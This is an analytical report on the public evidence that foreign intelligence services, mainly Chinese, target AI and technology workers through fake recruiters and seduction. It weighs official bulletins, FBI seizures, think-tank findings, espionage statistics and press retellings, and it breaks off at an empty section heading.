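Counterintelligence agencies have described approaches by fake recruiters in more detail than any other kind. Nearly all the targets they describe had access to government secrets or worked on government policy. The main joint warning of 2026 does not mention AI or technology staff. Other official statements mention AI experts, but none of the main ones cites a case of an intelligence service approaching someone at a frontier AI company. Agencies have also published large counts of suspicious contacts, but these don't show how many of the people contacted worked on AI.

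### The Five Eyes bulletin

On 3 June 2026, security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a bulletin about recruitment through online job sites. In the full text, available as the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, the agencies blame China's military intelligence services, which is more specific than "China-aligned", but they do not give their evidence.

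The agencies describe a process that starts when someone posing as a consultancy, think tank or personnel firm outside China advertises for a foreign policy or defence analyst. Applicants send in their CVs, and the recruiters rank them by how likely they are to have access to sensitive information. Any interview takes place online. The interviewer may ask about the applicant's government contacts or, if the applicant is in the military, about their unit, home base or ship.

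The candidate then writes a trial report on a subject such as China's relations with another country. Afterwards, the recruiter says the client needs more privileged information for any further reports, and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. The candidate earns from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, and the recruiter may offer more for more sensitive material. The money often comes from the account of somebody the candidate has never met.

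This is cultivation, but the target makes contact first by applying. The service learns who needs work and what they know before it asks for anything improper, and even the CVs of people it rejects may be useful.

The agencies list three groups at risk: people with security clearances, especially in defence, foreign affairs and intelligence; military personnel; and people with indirect access to government information. The third group includes academics, journalists, freelance writers, think-tank employees and anyone with links to the defence, security, policy or economic sectors.

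The list does not include AI companies, engineers or technology workers. Its last phrase could cover someone who handles an AI company's military contracts or lobbies for it in Washington, but that would be because of their government links rather than their knowledge of models. An engineer on a model-training team would have little reason to answer an advertisement for a defence analyst.

Below the joint text, Canada's own agencies warn more generally that foreign services recruit people in sensitive public, private and academic jobs, partly to obtain technology. This warning could easily cover AI staff, although it does not mention them.

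The bulletin does not name any cases or give a count. But the agencies say they have identified people who took part in such schemes, and that some faced prosecution or lost their jobs or clearances.

### The 13 websites

A week later, on 10 June, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had seized 13 web domains belonging to fake consultancies and similar fronts. In an affidavit much more detailed than the bulletin, the FBI alleges that the people behind the sites had been creating them since November 2023, using stolen identities, invented staff and AI-generated photographs. They allegedly advertised on hiring platforms, had recruits sign contracts and confidentiality agreements to look legitimate, and pressed them for "insider" information.

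According to Lybrand's CNN report, *FBI seizes over a dozen websites*, the affidavit lists seven unnamed people whom the sites recruited. The recruiters asked them for papers on subjects including US-China relations, Iran and the war between Israel and the Palestinians. It is unclear whether anyone handed over classified material. One site carried testimonials from characters in the comedy film *Anchorman*, so the deception was not always careful.

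This is strong evidence on the first of the three tests. The FBI attested to the contacts under oath, and recruits went as far as writing reports and receiving payment.

The link to Chinese intelligence is less certain. The affidavit alleges a conspiracy to commit bribery of current and former officials, identity theft and international money laundering. The FBI could show that all three probably happened without proving who the final client was. Lybrand says the FBI believes the people running the sites acted "wittingly or unwittingly" for the Chinese government.

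Roman Rozhavsky, the FBI assistant director who had made similar statements about Ding and D'iu, was less cautious in the announcement, saying the sites showed how far the Chinese government's intelligence services would go. The people behind the sites have denied that any foreign government was involved. Their denial is weak evidence, because a front company exists to hide its client, and an intermediary might sincerely believe the denial even if it were false.

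None of the reported recruits was an AI employee. One of the platforms used, Wellfound, specialises in start-up jobs, so AI engineers may well have seen the advertisements. But the advertised job titles included "Senior Analyst" and "International Affairs Consultant", and the Justice Department described the targets as people with access to sensitive government information.

### The fake consultancies and the "AI researcher"

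The most direct published link between fake recruiters and AI researchers comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD). In March 2025, its analyst Max Lesser told Reuters that a network of fake consulting and headhunting firms was targeting "former government employees and AI researchers" (Vicens 2025, *Secretive Chinese network tries to lure fired US federal workers*).

The evidence for the second half of that claim is thin. FDD (2025) says in its memo on the network that the website of Dustrategy, a supposed headhunting firm, had carried three "case studies", about a networking specialist, a geopolitical risk analyst and an AI researcher. FDD inferred that the firm probably wanted to recruit people with similar experience. The case studies had disappeared by 18 March 2025.

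Dustrategy had copied part of its site from a real staffing company, so the case studies might have been filler to make the firm look busy. Even if it did want AI researchers, they could have been academics or employees of any company that uses AI. Neither FDD nor Reuters reported that the firm had contacted any AI researchers.

FDD's evidence that one group built the whole network is much stronger. Of the five companies involved, only Smiao Intelligence, a Chinese internet services firm, seemed real. For about three months, one server owned by the Chinese technology company Tencent hosted all five websites and apparently nothing else. Four of the five used the same little-known Chinese e-mail provider. When Dustrategy's site failed to load some content in 2024, the error message showed a database table with "smiao" in its name. Another firm, which claimed to be a research institute in Singapore,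 had copied the website of a roofing company in New Jersey.

This evidence does not identify the firms' client, and Reuters could not determine whether the firms had links to the Chinese government or had recruited any former federal workers. A man listed on LinkedIn as an employee of RiverMerge Strategies, another of the firms, told Reuters that an acquaintance he knew as "Eric" paid him $1,000 or $2,000 every few months to post job advertisements. He may have known as little about the client as the applicants did. One RiverMerge advertisement showed more than 200 applications, so even a crude front can attract many applicants.

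FDD's case that Chinese intelligence is involved depends partly on similarities to older operations, at least one of which is proven. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who ran a fake consultancy, pleaded guilty in a US court in 2020 to acting as an agent of a foreign power. According to FDD, Yeo collected more than 400 CVs, over 90% of them from military and government personnel with clearances, and passed them to Chinese intelligence. Court records cited by Vicens show that his handlers told him to find out whether targets disliked their jobs, had money troubles or had children to support. Those questions would work equally well on an engineer, but Yeo was looking for people with government access.

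The later networks had similar targets. Government Executive's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings* (2025) described a set of sites, dating back to 2021, that apparently targeted former federal workers and policy experts. One had recently offered more than $8,500 a month for a remote policy analyst.

In June 2026 Bill Hayton, a China specialist, asked publicly whether a Singapore advisory firm approaching Western security analysts was a front for Chinese intelligence. FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) describes how his question led to three more websites. One listed telephone numbers that regulators reserve for films and advertised "recent" publications dated months in the future. FDD acknowledges that the evidence does not concretely tie the four sites to Chinese intelligence.

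In May 2026 a man who claimed to be a Singaporean business consultant contacted a staff member of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He offered $10,000 for information about the committee's activities, according to a New York Times report cited in FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026). The staff member, like the former State Department official who was asked about Venezuela, reported a contact and a specific request, but neither of them worked in AI.

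Lesser told Nextgov/FCW that the wider network of more than 100 websites showed activity on a previously unknown scale, but that there was no clear sign of how often the sites had obtained anything from US personnel.

### Warnings that mention technology

In October 2023 Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, hosted the first joint public appearance by the heads of the Five Eyes domestic security agencies, at Stanford University in Silicon Valley. The chiefs accused China of stealing technology on an enormous scale and said AI was among the fields at risk. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, warned people working at the cutting edge of technology that they were of geopolitical interest, even if they did not follow geopolitics.

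Most of these warnings were claims about a trend, but Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic security agency, described a particular case. He said Chinese intelligence had recruited a visiting professor, paid him and sent him to an Australian research institution with a list of information to collect. He did not name the professor or the institution. Nothing he said about the case suggests that it involved an AI company.

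US counterintelligence has come closer to identifying AI staff as targets. *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), a bulletin for universities from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), warns that China tries to recruit American experts in AI and machine learning, as well as in quantum technology, semiconductors and other fields. It also claims that foreign actors have poached AI experts from American research. But the bulletin uses "recruit" broadly, treating openly advertised talent programmes as part of the same problem, though it acknowledges that joining one is not in itself illegal.

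None of the NCSC's examples of talent poaching involves AI. In the most relevant one, a South Korean consulting firm offered American semiconductor experts more than $300 an hour to work for unnamed clients. The NCSC states that the firm was a front for China's People's Liberation Army. If this is right, China has already used a fake recruiter to reach technical experts in industry, and it could plausibly make the same offer to people who train AI models. But the NCSC does not name the firm or explain how it established the link, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

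When the FBI seized the 13 domains, Dominique Evans, who heads its Norfolk office, said that the Chinese government used fraudulent job postings and other deceptions to pursue American innovation and research. That statement would cover AI companies, but the case was about government information, so her remark about innovation is better read as a claim about a trend.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, cited a case from a frontier company. According to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026), he connected the charge against Alfozan with competition in AI. That competition may explain why someone would want OpenAI's secrets, but his claim adds no evidence that a foreign service was in contact with Alfozan.

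Former officials have told Congress much the same as the agencies. At the House Intelligence Committee's hearing on 21 July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at companies that build frontier models. In DiMolfetta's account of the hearing, no witness described an approach to an AI employee. Cilluffo's reasoning is persuasive as a judgement about what a sensible spy would want, but it is not a report of what spies have done.

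David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, later gave the committee a longer analysis, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. It lists hacking, insiders and distillation as the three main threats to frontier AI companies. Its only example of an insider is Ding, whom Feith describes as having been convicted of economic espionage, but that part of the verdict was overturned over the summer.

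Distillation is the only one of the three threats on which the agencies have published a detailed warning about frontier companies. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes this warning, a September 2026 advisory. The agencies do not appear to have published anything similar about approaches to the companies' staff.

The gap may mean that the agencies know of few such approaches. It may also be that personal approaches are harder to discuss publicly without exposing people. Distillation leaves traces in a company's records of how customers use its models, and agencies can describe these without identifying an employee or an informant, while an account of a personal approach might reveal both.

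### What the counts measure

Four sets of official figures often appear in discussions of Chinese espionage.

| Count | How officials made it | What it counts | Can outsiders pick out AI staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI5, October 2023: more than 20,000 people | The agency's own estimate, by an unpublished method | People in Britain whom Chinese spies had approached covertly online | No |
| German domestic intelligence, 2017: at least 10,000 people | A months-long investigation of fake networking profiles | Germans whom Chinese intelligence had targeted through LinkedIn | No |
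| House Homeland Security Committee, February 2025: more than 60 cases | Staff collected public cases from about four years | Cases linked to the Chinese Communist Party, including trade-secret theft and the harassment of dissidents | Partly, by reading each case |
| US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, 2024: more than 32,000 reports | Defence contractors and others under its oversight sent in reports | Suspicious contacts | No |

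McCallum gave the British figure to the BBC around the time of the Stanford meeting. It was a running total with no published start date, so nobody can convert it into a yearly rate. MI5's 2021 figure of at least 10,000 people over five years covered hostile states in general, so the two figures don't show that Chinese approaches doubled.

The British and German figures both count people contacted, so an ignored invitation may well count as much as a long correspondence. According to FDD, William Evanina, a former head of the NCSC, explained the high totals by saying that sending friend requests to thousands of people from a computer in China is more efficient than sending a spy abroad to recruit one of them. The totals also depend on the agencies' unpublished judgement that the profiles belonged to Chinese intelligence.

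Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so some of its employees could be among the 20,000, but MI5 has not published a breakdown by employer or profession. The German agency was particularly worried about parliaments, ministries and other public bodies, which suggests that many of its 10,000 were in politics or government. FDD also cites a French count of more than 4,000 people contacted through LinkedIn and other networks, which likewise doesn't show whether any were AI staff.

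The congressional tally is much smaller, but readers can look up the cases and check what each defendant did. However, a public case may involve no intelligence approach, as the Ding prosecution shows.

The number of prosecutions can rise because the authorities are trying harder. Nextgov/FCW found at least five cases announced in 2025 in which prosecutors accused current or former US government personnel of passing information to foreign intelligence services, compared with typically one or two in each of the previous three years. But much of the alleged conduct began in 2024 or earlier, so the increase in announcements does not show that spying rose in 2025. The count also covers only government personnel, so it excludes people who have only worked for AI companies.

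The same caution applies to the FBI's July 2026 announcement of 113 foreign spy arrests and a 53% rise in counterintelligence arrests, which Legis1 (2026) reported. Arrest totals measure what the FBI did about suspected spies, not how many people those spies contacted.

### Why defence contractors have figures and AI companies do not

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) can count contacts because US rules require cleared contractors to report them. These are companies that the government has approved to handle classified information. They must report attempts to gain unauthorised access to that information or to compromise a cleared employee. They must also report contacts between cleared employees and known or suspected foreign intelligence officers, and contacts suggesting that a foreign service may be trying to exploit someone.

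Contractors have good reason to comply, because a company that breaks the rules risks losing its clearance and therefore its classified work. The DCSA oversees about 13,000 facilities, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). It can therefore compare reports from many companies, which may show that the same false customer contacted two firms that have never spoken to each other.

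Reports from cleared facilities rose from nearly 24,000 in the 2021 financial year, according to HSToday, to more than 32,000 in 2024, according to David Cattler, who was the agency's director when he gave the figure in August 2025. Foreign services may have become more active, but training also makes employees report more. In November 2025, for example, the US Army sent more than a million people a memo about fake companies and recruiters. A reminder like that could increase reports even if the number of contacts stayed the same.

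Cattler said the agency considered only 3,000 to 4,000 of the 32,000 reports serious, or roughly one in ten. Another DCSA official, quoted in Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, spoke of 30,000 contacts a year and 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity, which is closer to one in seven. The officials may have been describing different years, or "serious" and "credible" may be different standards.

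The figures also mix several kinds of activity. HSToday describes attempts to obtain classified information or technology as well as attempts to compromise cleared employees, so the same total can include both a suspicious request to buy a component and an attempt to cultivate an engineer. The DCSA uses the reports to identify technology sectors that foreign actors target, but working on AI for a defence contractor is not the same as working at a frontier AI company.

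No comparable duty applies to AI companies in general. One that takes on classified work must follow the rules for cleared contractors, but those rules mainly concern classified information and cleared employees. They would not normally cover a stranger asking an uncleared researcher about an unreleased commercial model. The company can still report the approach to the FBI, and the FBI can keep its own count, but neither has to publish anything.

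Feith proposes a voluntary arrangement in which the government would offer a company threat intelligence, security assessments and a named counterintelligence contact once its technology becomes strategically important. Stronger obligations would come only with classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access. A worried employer would have someone to call, but the arrangement would not necessarily produce figures like the DCSA's, because companies could still choose which contacts to report.

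According to DiMolfetta, the White House has told national security agencies to help protect American AI, but by July 2026 it had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it had ordered for quantum research.

A reporting duty would also have drawbacks. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and a rule requiring staff to report every odd message from abroad could turn ordinary contact with former classmates or colleagues into a security matter. Judging by the DCSA's experience, most reports would probably not lead to a serious finding. Readers could learn little about espionage from a published total unless it came with the number of contacts that investigators had confirmed.

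### China's denials and the evidence agencies withhold

China denies the allegations. Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026), a Reuters report on the June bulletin, notes that Beijing has repeatedly called such claims "pure fabrication and malicious slander". The Chinese embassy in Washington told Nextgov/FCW that it opposed spying accusations that lacked a factual basis. Asked about the network around Smiao, the embassy told Reuters that China was unaware of any of the companies.

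The last reply is the most specific, but an embassy might well not know about an intelligence operation. In an earlier embassy statement to the ICIJ, an international group of investigative journalists, the claim that China opposes all cyberattacks describes policy and is little evidence about any particular case. The complaint about missing facts deserves more weight because the agencies often ask the public to accept an attribution without seeing the evidence for it.

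Counterintelligence agencies have ordinary reasons to withhold details of their cases. Evidence that links a fake recruiter to an intelligence service may come from an informant, an intercepted message or access to the service's own computers, and publishing it could expose the source. A public statement during an investigation might prompt suspects to destroy records. The people contacted may be witnesses, or may have done something embarrassing without committing a crime. In US criminal cases, prosecutors can ask a judge to let them replace classified evidence with a summary, and they sometimes drop a charge rather than reveal the original.

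When agencies keep their evidence secret, outsiders usually cannot tell a weak attribution from a strong one. The domain seizure shows that agencies can disclose some of it. The FBI kept the recruits' names out of its affidavit, but the Justice Department published all 13 web addresses, several of the hiring platforms and the methods of payment. Employers and job-seekers could search their own records for these details, and analysts could look for related sites. No agency appears to have published a similar list of fake recruiters aimed at AI engineers.

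## What lies behind the reports of fake recruiters and seduction in Silicon Valley?

Much of the public reporting on spies seducing engineers in Silicon Valley goes back to an October 2025 article in the Times of London, which said that Chinese and Russian operatives were waging "sex warfare" on the American technology industry. Its most quoted source, James Mulvenon, described messages he had received himself, but he is a consultant on China and does not work at an AI company.

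Some reports of fake recruiters have better evidence, though most people known to have received the messages were officials, policy analysts or journalists. No employee of a frontier AI company appears to have published a first-person account of either approach under their own name. The closest is the anonymous Google engineer's story of the woman at the gym.

### The "sex warfare" article

Three articles repeat most of what the Times's sources said: NDTV's *Spy Who Married a Techie*, Ynetnews' *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows*, and an article on the technology site TechSpot. According to Ynetnews, the Times interviewed five US intelligence experts. The table lists the main claims.

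| Claim | Who made it | Was it first-hand? | What the source does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulvenon was getting "an enormous number" of LinkedIn requests from similar young Chinese women | James Mulvenon, named | Yes, as to the requests | Chief intelligence officer of Pamir Consulting, which advises US companies investing in China |
| Two Chinese women tried to get into a conference in Virginia on the risks of Chinese investment | Mulvenon | Apparently | As above |
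| Chinese investors buy into start-ups funded by the Pentagon in order to cut off that funding | Mulvenon | No, it is his analysis | As above |
| A Russian woman married an American aerospace engineer and spied for years | A former intelligence officer, unnamed | Unclear | Advises Silicon Valley founders on screening foreign investors |
| Chinese officials recorded everything a founder said at a start-up competition | A biotech chief executive, unnamed in Ynetnews | Yes | Ran a company that has since closed |
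| China exploits gaps in American law, and Silicon Valley is "the Wild West" | Jeff Stoff, named | No, it is a judgement | Former US government analyst of China |

Mulvenon's account is good evidence that he received the requests. He has studied espionage for about 30 years, and a China specialist who advises investors would be a sensible target for Chinese intelligence. But the published quotations don't include the number of requests, the profiles or any messages, and he seems to have been suspicious mainly because the senders looked alike. Fraudsters also use photographs of attractive young women, often on many similar profiles at once. The retellings leave out whether he accepted a request and what the sender then asked for, which would be much better evidence than a photograph.

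The two women at the conference had detailed information about the event, and the organisers turned them away. Chinese intelligence might well want to know what was said there, but so might a Chinese investor, a lawyer or a journalist.

The story of the Russian wife is the article's only account of a completed seduction. Ynetnews gives the fullest version. Investigators reportedly found that the woman had attended a modelling academy and then a "soft power" school in Russia, dropped out of sight for a decade and reappeared in the United States as a cryptocurrency expert. Her husband "had no idea". The former officer named neither of them and mentioned no charge, and none of the retellings includes what she learned or whom she told. Her unusual biography is a reason to investigate her, but it doesn't prove that she was a spy.

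He also said that such marriages were "so prevalent", but one anonymous case can't show how common they are. Russia has run operations that lasted for years. The FBI arrested ten Russian agents in 2010, some of whom had raised children in the United States, but most of the couples among them were pairs of agents rather than an agent and a target.

Both Mulvenon and the former officer sell advice about the kind of threat they described. They may still be right, since people who do this work see cases that others don't. But they hear mostly from worried clients, and an alarming newspaper story is good for their business.

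Only one case in the retellings led to a conviction, and it involved neither seduction nor AI. Klaus Pflugbeil tried to sell Tesla's battery secrets to undercover agents and received a two-year sentence in December 2024. He is a Canadian who lived in China, although Ynetnews calls him a Chinese national.

### What the retellings changed

NDTV opened with an unsourced scene in which a man meets a brilliant, charming woman at a conference and realises years later that she was part of an intelligence operation. The scene resembles the aerospace story, except that the husband in that story never found out. NDTV then called it "the reality of espionage in Silicon Valley today".

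NDTV also added material from Politico about the San Francisco power broker Rose Pak and the 2008 Olympic torch relay. This probably came from a feature that Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) summarised in July 2018, so some of the evidence NDTV presented as current was at least seven years old.

NDTV and TechSpot referred to "operatives", who might be anyone working for a foreign interest, including a company. Ynetnews was more specific, reporting that Chinese and Russian intelligence agencies were using women who posed as investors, researchers and romantic partners. TechSpot also reported Mulvenon's messages as targeting by foreign operatives, but the words it quoted from him describe only the women's appearance and the number of requests.

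The retellings also left out details readers need to judge the sources. Ynetnews mentioned that the former officer now advises founders, but NDTV and TechSpot described him only as a former counterintelligence officer. TechSpot didn't say what Pamir Consulting does.

Elon Musk then gave the story a much larger audience. He shared a screenshot of it with the joke "If she's a 10, you're an asset", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's "If She's A 10" Remark*. Loktej's *Elon Musk warns of Chinese and Russian honey traps*, from an Indian news site, presented the joke as a warning from the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Musk was reacting to a newspaper headline, so his post is not testimony from inside the AI industry, even though he also runs xAI.

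In one sceptical retelling, *If You're a Tech Worker With an Attractive Girlfriend*, Wilkins complained that it was not always clear whether the sources were reporting facts or hunches. Wilkins also quoted Amanda Ohlke of the International Spy Museum in Washington, who said there is no official data on honeypots. The lack of data is a fair objection to calling honeypots "so prevalent", but it does not show that they are rare.

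Within a week the New York Post published an interview with Aliia Roza, who describes herself as a former Russian spy trained in seduction. She said that agents arrange chance encounters at cafés and gyms, flatter the target, invent mutual friends through fake accounts and eventually threaten to disappear unless they get the information. Her own missions took place in Europe and Britain, according to Euromaidan Press' *Former spy reveals how Chinese, Russian agents seduce Silicon Valley specialists*, although the headline presents her account as a description of what happens in California. She now works as a coach in Los Angeles and is writing a book and filming a documentary about sexual espionage in the technology world. She may know how Russia trained its agents, but she has no evident first-hand knowledge of operations against Silicon Valley, especially Chinese ones.

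The Google engineer's encounter, reported a year later, also began at a gym. This is a very weak match, because people often meet at gyms for ordinary reasons.

The story predates 2025. Khoury, writing on the legal website FindLaw, relayed an earlier report from the Mercury News, a Silicon Valley newspaper, that Russian intelligence officers were using sex workers at an expensive local hotel.

### Who has heard from a fake recruiter

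The reports that mention AI engineers have the least evidence behind them. In April 2025, six months before the Times article, Pirate Wires' *Spy Season* mentioned "lascivious rumors" of Chinese women approaching engineers in AI and defence technology, but gave no source, number or incident. Everhem's undated *Inside the Secret War for Silicon Valley's Brains* claims that fake recruiters approach mid-level AI researchers and gradually move from general talk about training methods to questions about particular designs. It attributes this to unnamed "Western counterintelligence officials". The description of cultivation is plausible, but it could have been written from the official warnings about government staff alone.

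A headline can also make the targeting of AI researchers seem better established than it is. *Reuters*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Babel, said that China was trying to lure dismissed US employees, "including AI researchers". It was relaying the Reuters news agency's report on the Smiao network. The only published evidence about AI researchers in that case was Dustrategy's "case study".

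The better-documented approaches involved people in other fields. ICIJ reported that two consultancies had contacted its journalists after it published an investigation into China's repression of critics abroad. One sent a "cooperation invitation letter" and claimed to be based in Singapore. The journalists had the messages, and the timing gives some reason to suspect a connection with China, but it does not show who was behind the consultancies.

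The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* reproduces New York Times reporting on the supposed consultant who contacted one of the committee's aides in 2026. The man, who called himself Chen, repeatedly promised $2,000 in advance. The committee quickly concluded that he was probably a Chinese intelligence officer or contractor. Its staff know the subject well, and the aide's messages recorded what Chen asked for and offered. But the committee exists to investigate the Chinese Communist Party, and it was judging an approach to one of its own employees.

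OpenAI has seen ChatGPT users writing messages of this kind. Its *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) describes a small network of accounts whose users wrote as employees of three organisations supposedly concerned with geopolitics. They gave the model instructions in Chinese and worked mostly during business hours in mainland China. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on other accounts that had drafted e-mails for a "Nimbus Hub Consulting" in Hong Kong. Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that the e-mails invited American state officials and analysts of business and finance policy to paid consultations. CyberScoop noted that the accounts' users hid their location and wrote in the simplified characters used in mainland China.

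A recipient would have seen only a polite English e-mail from Hong Kong. OpenAI saw the language the senders worked in and, in the first case, their working hours. This evidence makes it likely that the senders were in mainland China, but it does not identify their employer.

### "Charles Chen" at Stanford

In May 2025 the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published one of the more detailed accounts of a personal approach in the area. Its article, *INVESTIGATION*, described a man calling himself Charles Chen who had posed as a Stanford student and contacted several students through social media. He asked one of them, whom the article called Anna, about networking and then whether she spoke Mandarin. He urged her to visit Beijing, offered to pay for the trip and sent screenshots of a bank balance to prove he could. He also wanted to talk only through the Chinese version of WeChat.

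Chen advised Anna to stay in China for between 24 and 144 hours to avoid scrutiny over a visa. This advice did not require inside knowledge, because China then openly offered visa-free transit stays of those lengths. It is more worrying that he knew things about her that she had not told him, and that he publicly asked her to delete screenshots of their conversation. However, the article does not specify what he knew, and some apps alert a sender when somebody takes a screenshot, which could explain how he knew about hers.

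It is reasonable to suspect a Chinese state interest, mainly because of his choice of targets. According to the Review, he had posed as a student for years and contacted almost only women who researched China. A man who harasses women or a romance fraudster would have no obvious reason to prefer China researchers or to offer a free trip to Beijing, and the article mentions no request for money. His persistence and his display of a bank balance are weaker evidence, because the first could also fit a harasser and the second a fraudster.

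The article linked Chen to China's Ministry of State Security based on the judgement of unnamed China experts who had helped Anna and thought the link "likely". Its opening sentence called him an agent of the Chinese Communist Party without that qualification.

*‘Prime Target’* (Roberts, 2025) later reported that Elsa Johnson, who co-wrote the article, was among the students Chen had contacted. According to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings, she testified about it to a House committee on 26 March 2026 and said that federal agents believed Chen was working for the ministry. She also said the FBI had told her that China was watching her and her family. IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Claims Chinese Communist Party Spies Targeted Her* noted that the FBI has made no public statement about the case.

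Chen's contact with Johnson is one of the better supported cases in Silicon Valley, because she testified about her own experience as a named witness, and lying to Congress is a crime. The evidence for who was behind it is weaker, since it depends on her account of what the FBI told her in private. The case also doesn't show that AI staff were targeted, because Chen's known targets were students who study China.

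The Review also made the much broader claim that China runs a widespread intelligence operation at Stanford, particularly in AI and robotics. It interviewed more than a dozen people, most of them anonymously. One Chinese student said that many Chinese nationals had "handlers". The Review heard another story from a student, who had heard it from a professor, who had heard it from another student. Fear of retaliation is a good reason for anonymity, especially for people with relatives in China, but readers cannot tell how many of the sources had seen anything themselves.

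The only court case that the Review connected with Stanford is weaker evidence than the article suggests. Prosecutors indicted Chen Song, a visiting researcher, in 2020 for allegedly hiding ties to the Chinese military when she applied for a visa. They dropped the case in July 2021, which the article did not mention. The Western Journal wrote in its report on the investigation that she had been charged with espionage, but the case was about visa fraud.

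Stanford replied that it was looking into the reports and had contacted federal law enforcement. It also asked people not to confuse threats from the Chinese Communist Party with the university's Chinese and Chinese-American members. At the March 2026 hearing, Representative Haley Stevens, a Democrat, objected to "xenophobic attacks on our students" (Rodriguez, 2026, *Democrats Say Chinese Spying at Universities a 'Xenophobic Conspiracy Theory'*). This is a serious objection to the Review's treatment of Chinese students in general, but it is not evidence about whether somebody calling himself Charles Chen wrote to Johnson.

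### What else a suspicious message can be

An odd job offer or a flattering message to an engineer can have several explanations besides an intelligence approach. Most differ from one in what the sender eventually wants, so the first message may not help the engineer tell them apart.

| Who the sender may be | What would tell them apart | How much the recipient can see |
|---|---|---|
| A real headhunter | A registered firm, a real vacancy and interviews with the employer's own staff | Most of it, after a few calls |
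| A rival company | Who is paying for the conversation | The questions, but often not the client |
| A market-research company | A contract that forbids confidential information, and a caller who respects it | The contract and the questions, but often not the client |
| A romance or investment fraudster | A request for money, often in cryptocurrency | The request, if the conversation lasts long enough |
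| A North Korean team targeting software developers | A test or program that the candidate must run | The file, but not who made it |
| A foreign state hiring openly | Officials who give their names and whose government confirms the offer | Nearly everything except how the state will use the work |
| An intelligence service | Payments, servers or instructions that lead back to the service | Questions that grow more sensitive, unusually high pay and pressure for secrecy |

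A rival company can want the same secrets as a foreign government. Pirate Wires reported that a man accused of spying on the software company Rippling for its competitor Deel admitted in a 2025 affidavit that he had coordinated with Deel's chief executive. Deel has denied wrongdoing. If a stranger asks an AI engineer about an unreleased model, the engineer cannot tell from the question alone whether the stranger is working for a foreign government or a rival company.

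Paid calls are just as ambiguous. Expert networks, the market-research companies that arrange them for investors, have had scandals that involved no state. In 2011 Walter Shimoon, a manager at the electronics manufacturer Flextronics, pleaded guilty over a scheme in which he passed confidential information about Apple's products to investors through such a network. A respectable network warns its experts not to reveal secrets, so a caller who keeps asking for them is suspicious, but that doesn't show which country, if any, is behind the call. A media professional in India told TRT World for *The inside 'job'* that a "global expert network company" had approached him on LinkedIn, a description that would fit either a real network or a front.

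Romance fraud is common enough to account for many strange messages. The FBI received nearly 18,000 complaints about it in 2024, with reported losses of about $670 million. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency and used a chatbot for some of its conversations with young men in Indonesia. Job offers can also be fraudulent. A manager at Hoxhunt, which sells training against such deception, told Security Magazine that personalised recruitment scams were surging on LinkedIn and in company e-mail. Both he and Mulvenon, who warns about spies, have a commercial interest in their warnings.

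States sometimes imitate romance fraud. In 2017 the security company SecureWorks described "Mia Ash", a fake London photographer whose profile it linked to Iranian hackers. The person behind the profile spent weeks exchanging messages with an employee of a targeted company, then sent him a "photography survey" containing malware. SecureWorks could compare the malware and the fake accounts with the group's earlier activity, while the employee could see only the profile, the messages and an attachment.

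North Korean fake recruiters work in a similar way but usually seem to want money. In November 2023 the security company Palo Alto Networks described a campaign it called Contagious Interview, in which hackers posed as employers and asked software developers to download and run code during an interview. The code stole passwords and looked for cryptocurrency. In 2022 hackers took about $600 million from Ronin, the payment network of an online game, after an engineer reportedly opened a job offer that followed several rounds of fake interviews. The FBI blamed North Korea's Lazarus Group, which the US Treasury has tied to the country's main intelligence service.

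An AI engineer could easily receive one of these offers just because they write software. An intelligence service might really be behind the message, even if it had no interest in the engineer's models. Like the 2024 e-mails to OpenAI's staff, the approach would mostly be hacking. The engineer can also notice the request to run unfamiliar code without knowing anything about North Korea.

In 2025, for example, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) openly tried to recruit American technologists. Zero Day's *UAE Recruiting US Personnel Displaced by DOGE to Work on AI* reported that an Emirati brigadier general wanted to hire all of the roughly 30 technologists leaving the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team, to work on AI for the Emirati armed forces. His first e-mail came from a Hotmail address with "69" after his name, and one recipient said they believed it only because it had arrived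 through a Pentagon liaison office. He then met two technologists at a Washington hotel and told them he had money for them. None of those who spoke to Zero Day wanted the job.

Some members of the same team also heard from recruiters on LinkedIn and Reddit who offered to double their old government salaries. One recruiter claimed to represent a British company, but colleagues in Britain had never heard of it and nobody could find it online. The general's clumsy e-mail was genuine, but this offer remains unexplained. The company might have been a front for a state, a fraudster's invention or a very small business, and Zero Day reported no evidence showing which.

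Even a job with a real employer can conceal intelligence work. About a decade earlier, the Emirati company DarkMatter hired former US intelligence staff for what they thought were jobs protecting the UAE's networks. They then learned that the work included hacking other governments, dissidents and journalists for an Emirati intelligence agency. The Justice Department charged three of the Americans, who agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to resolve the case.

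## What do former insiders and advocates claim, and on what evidence?

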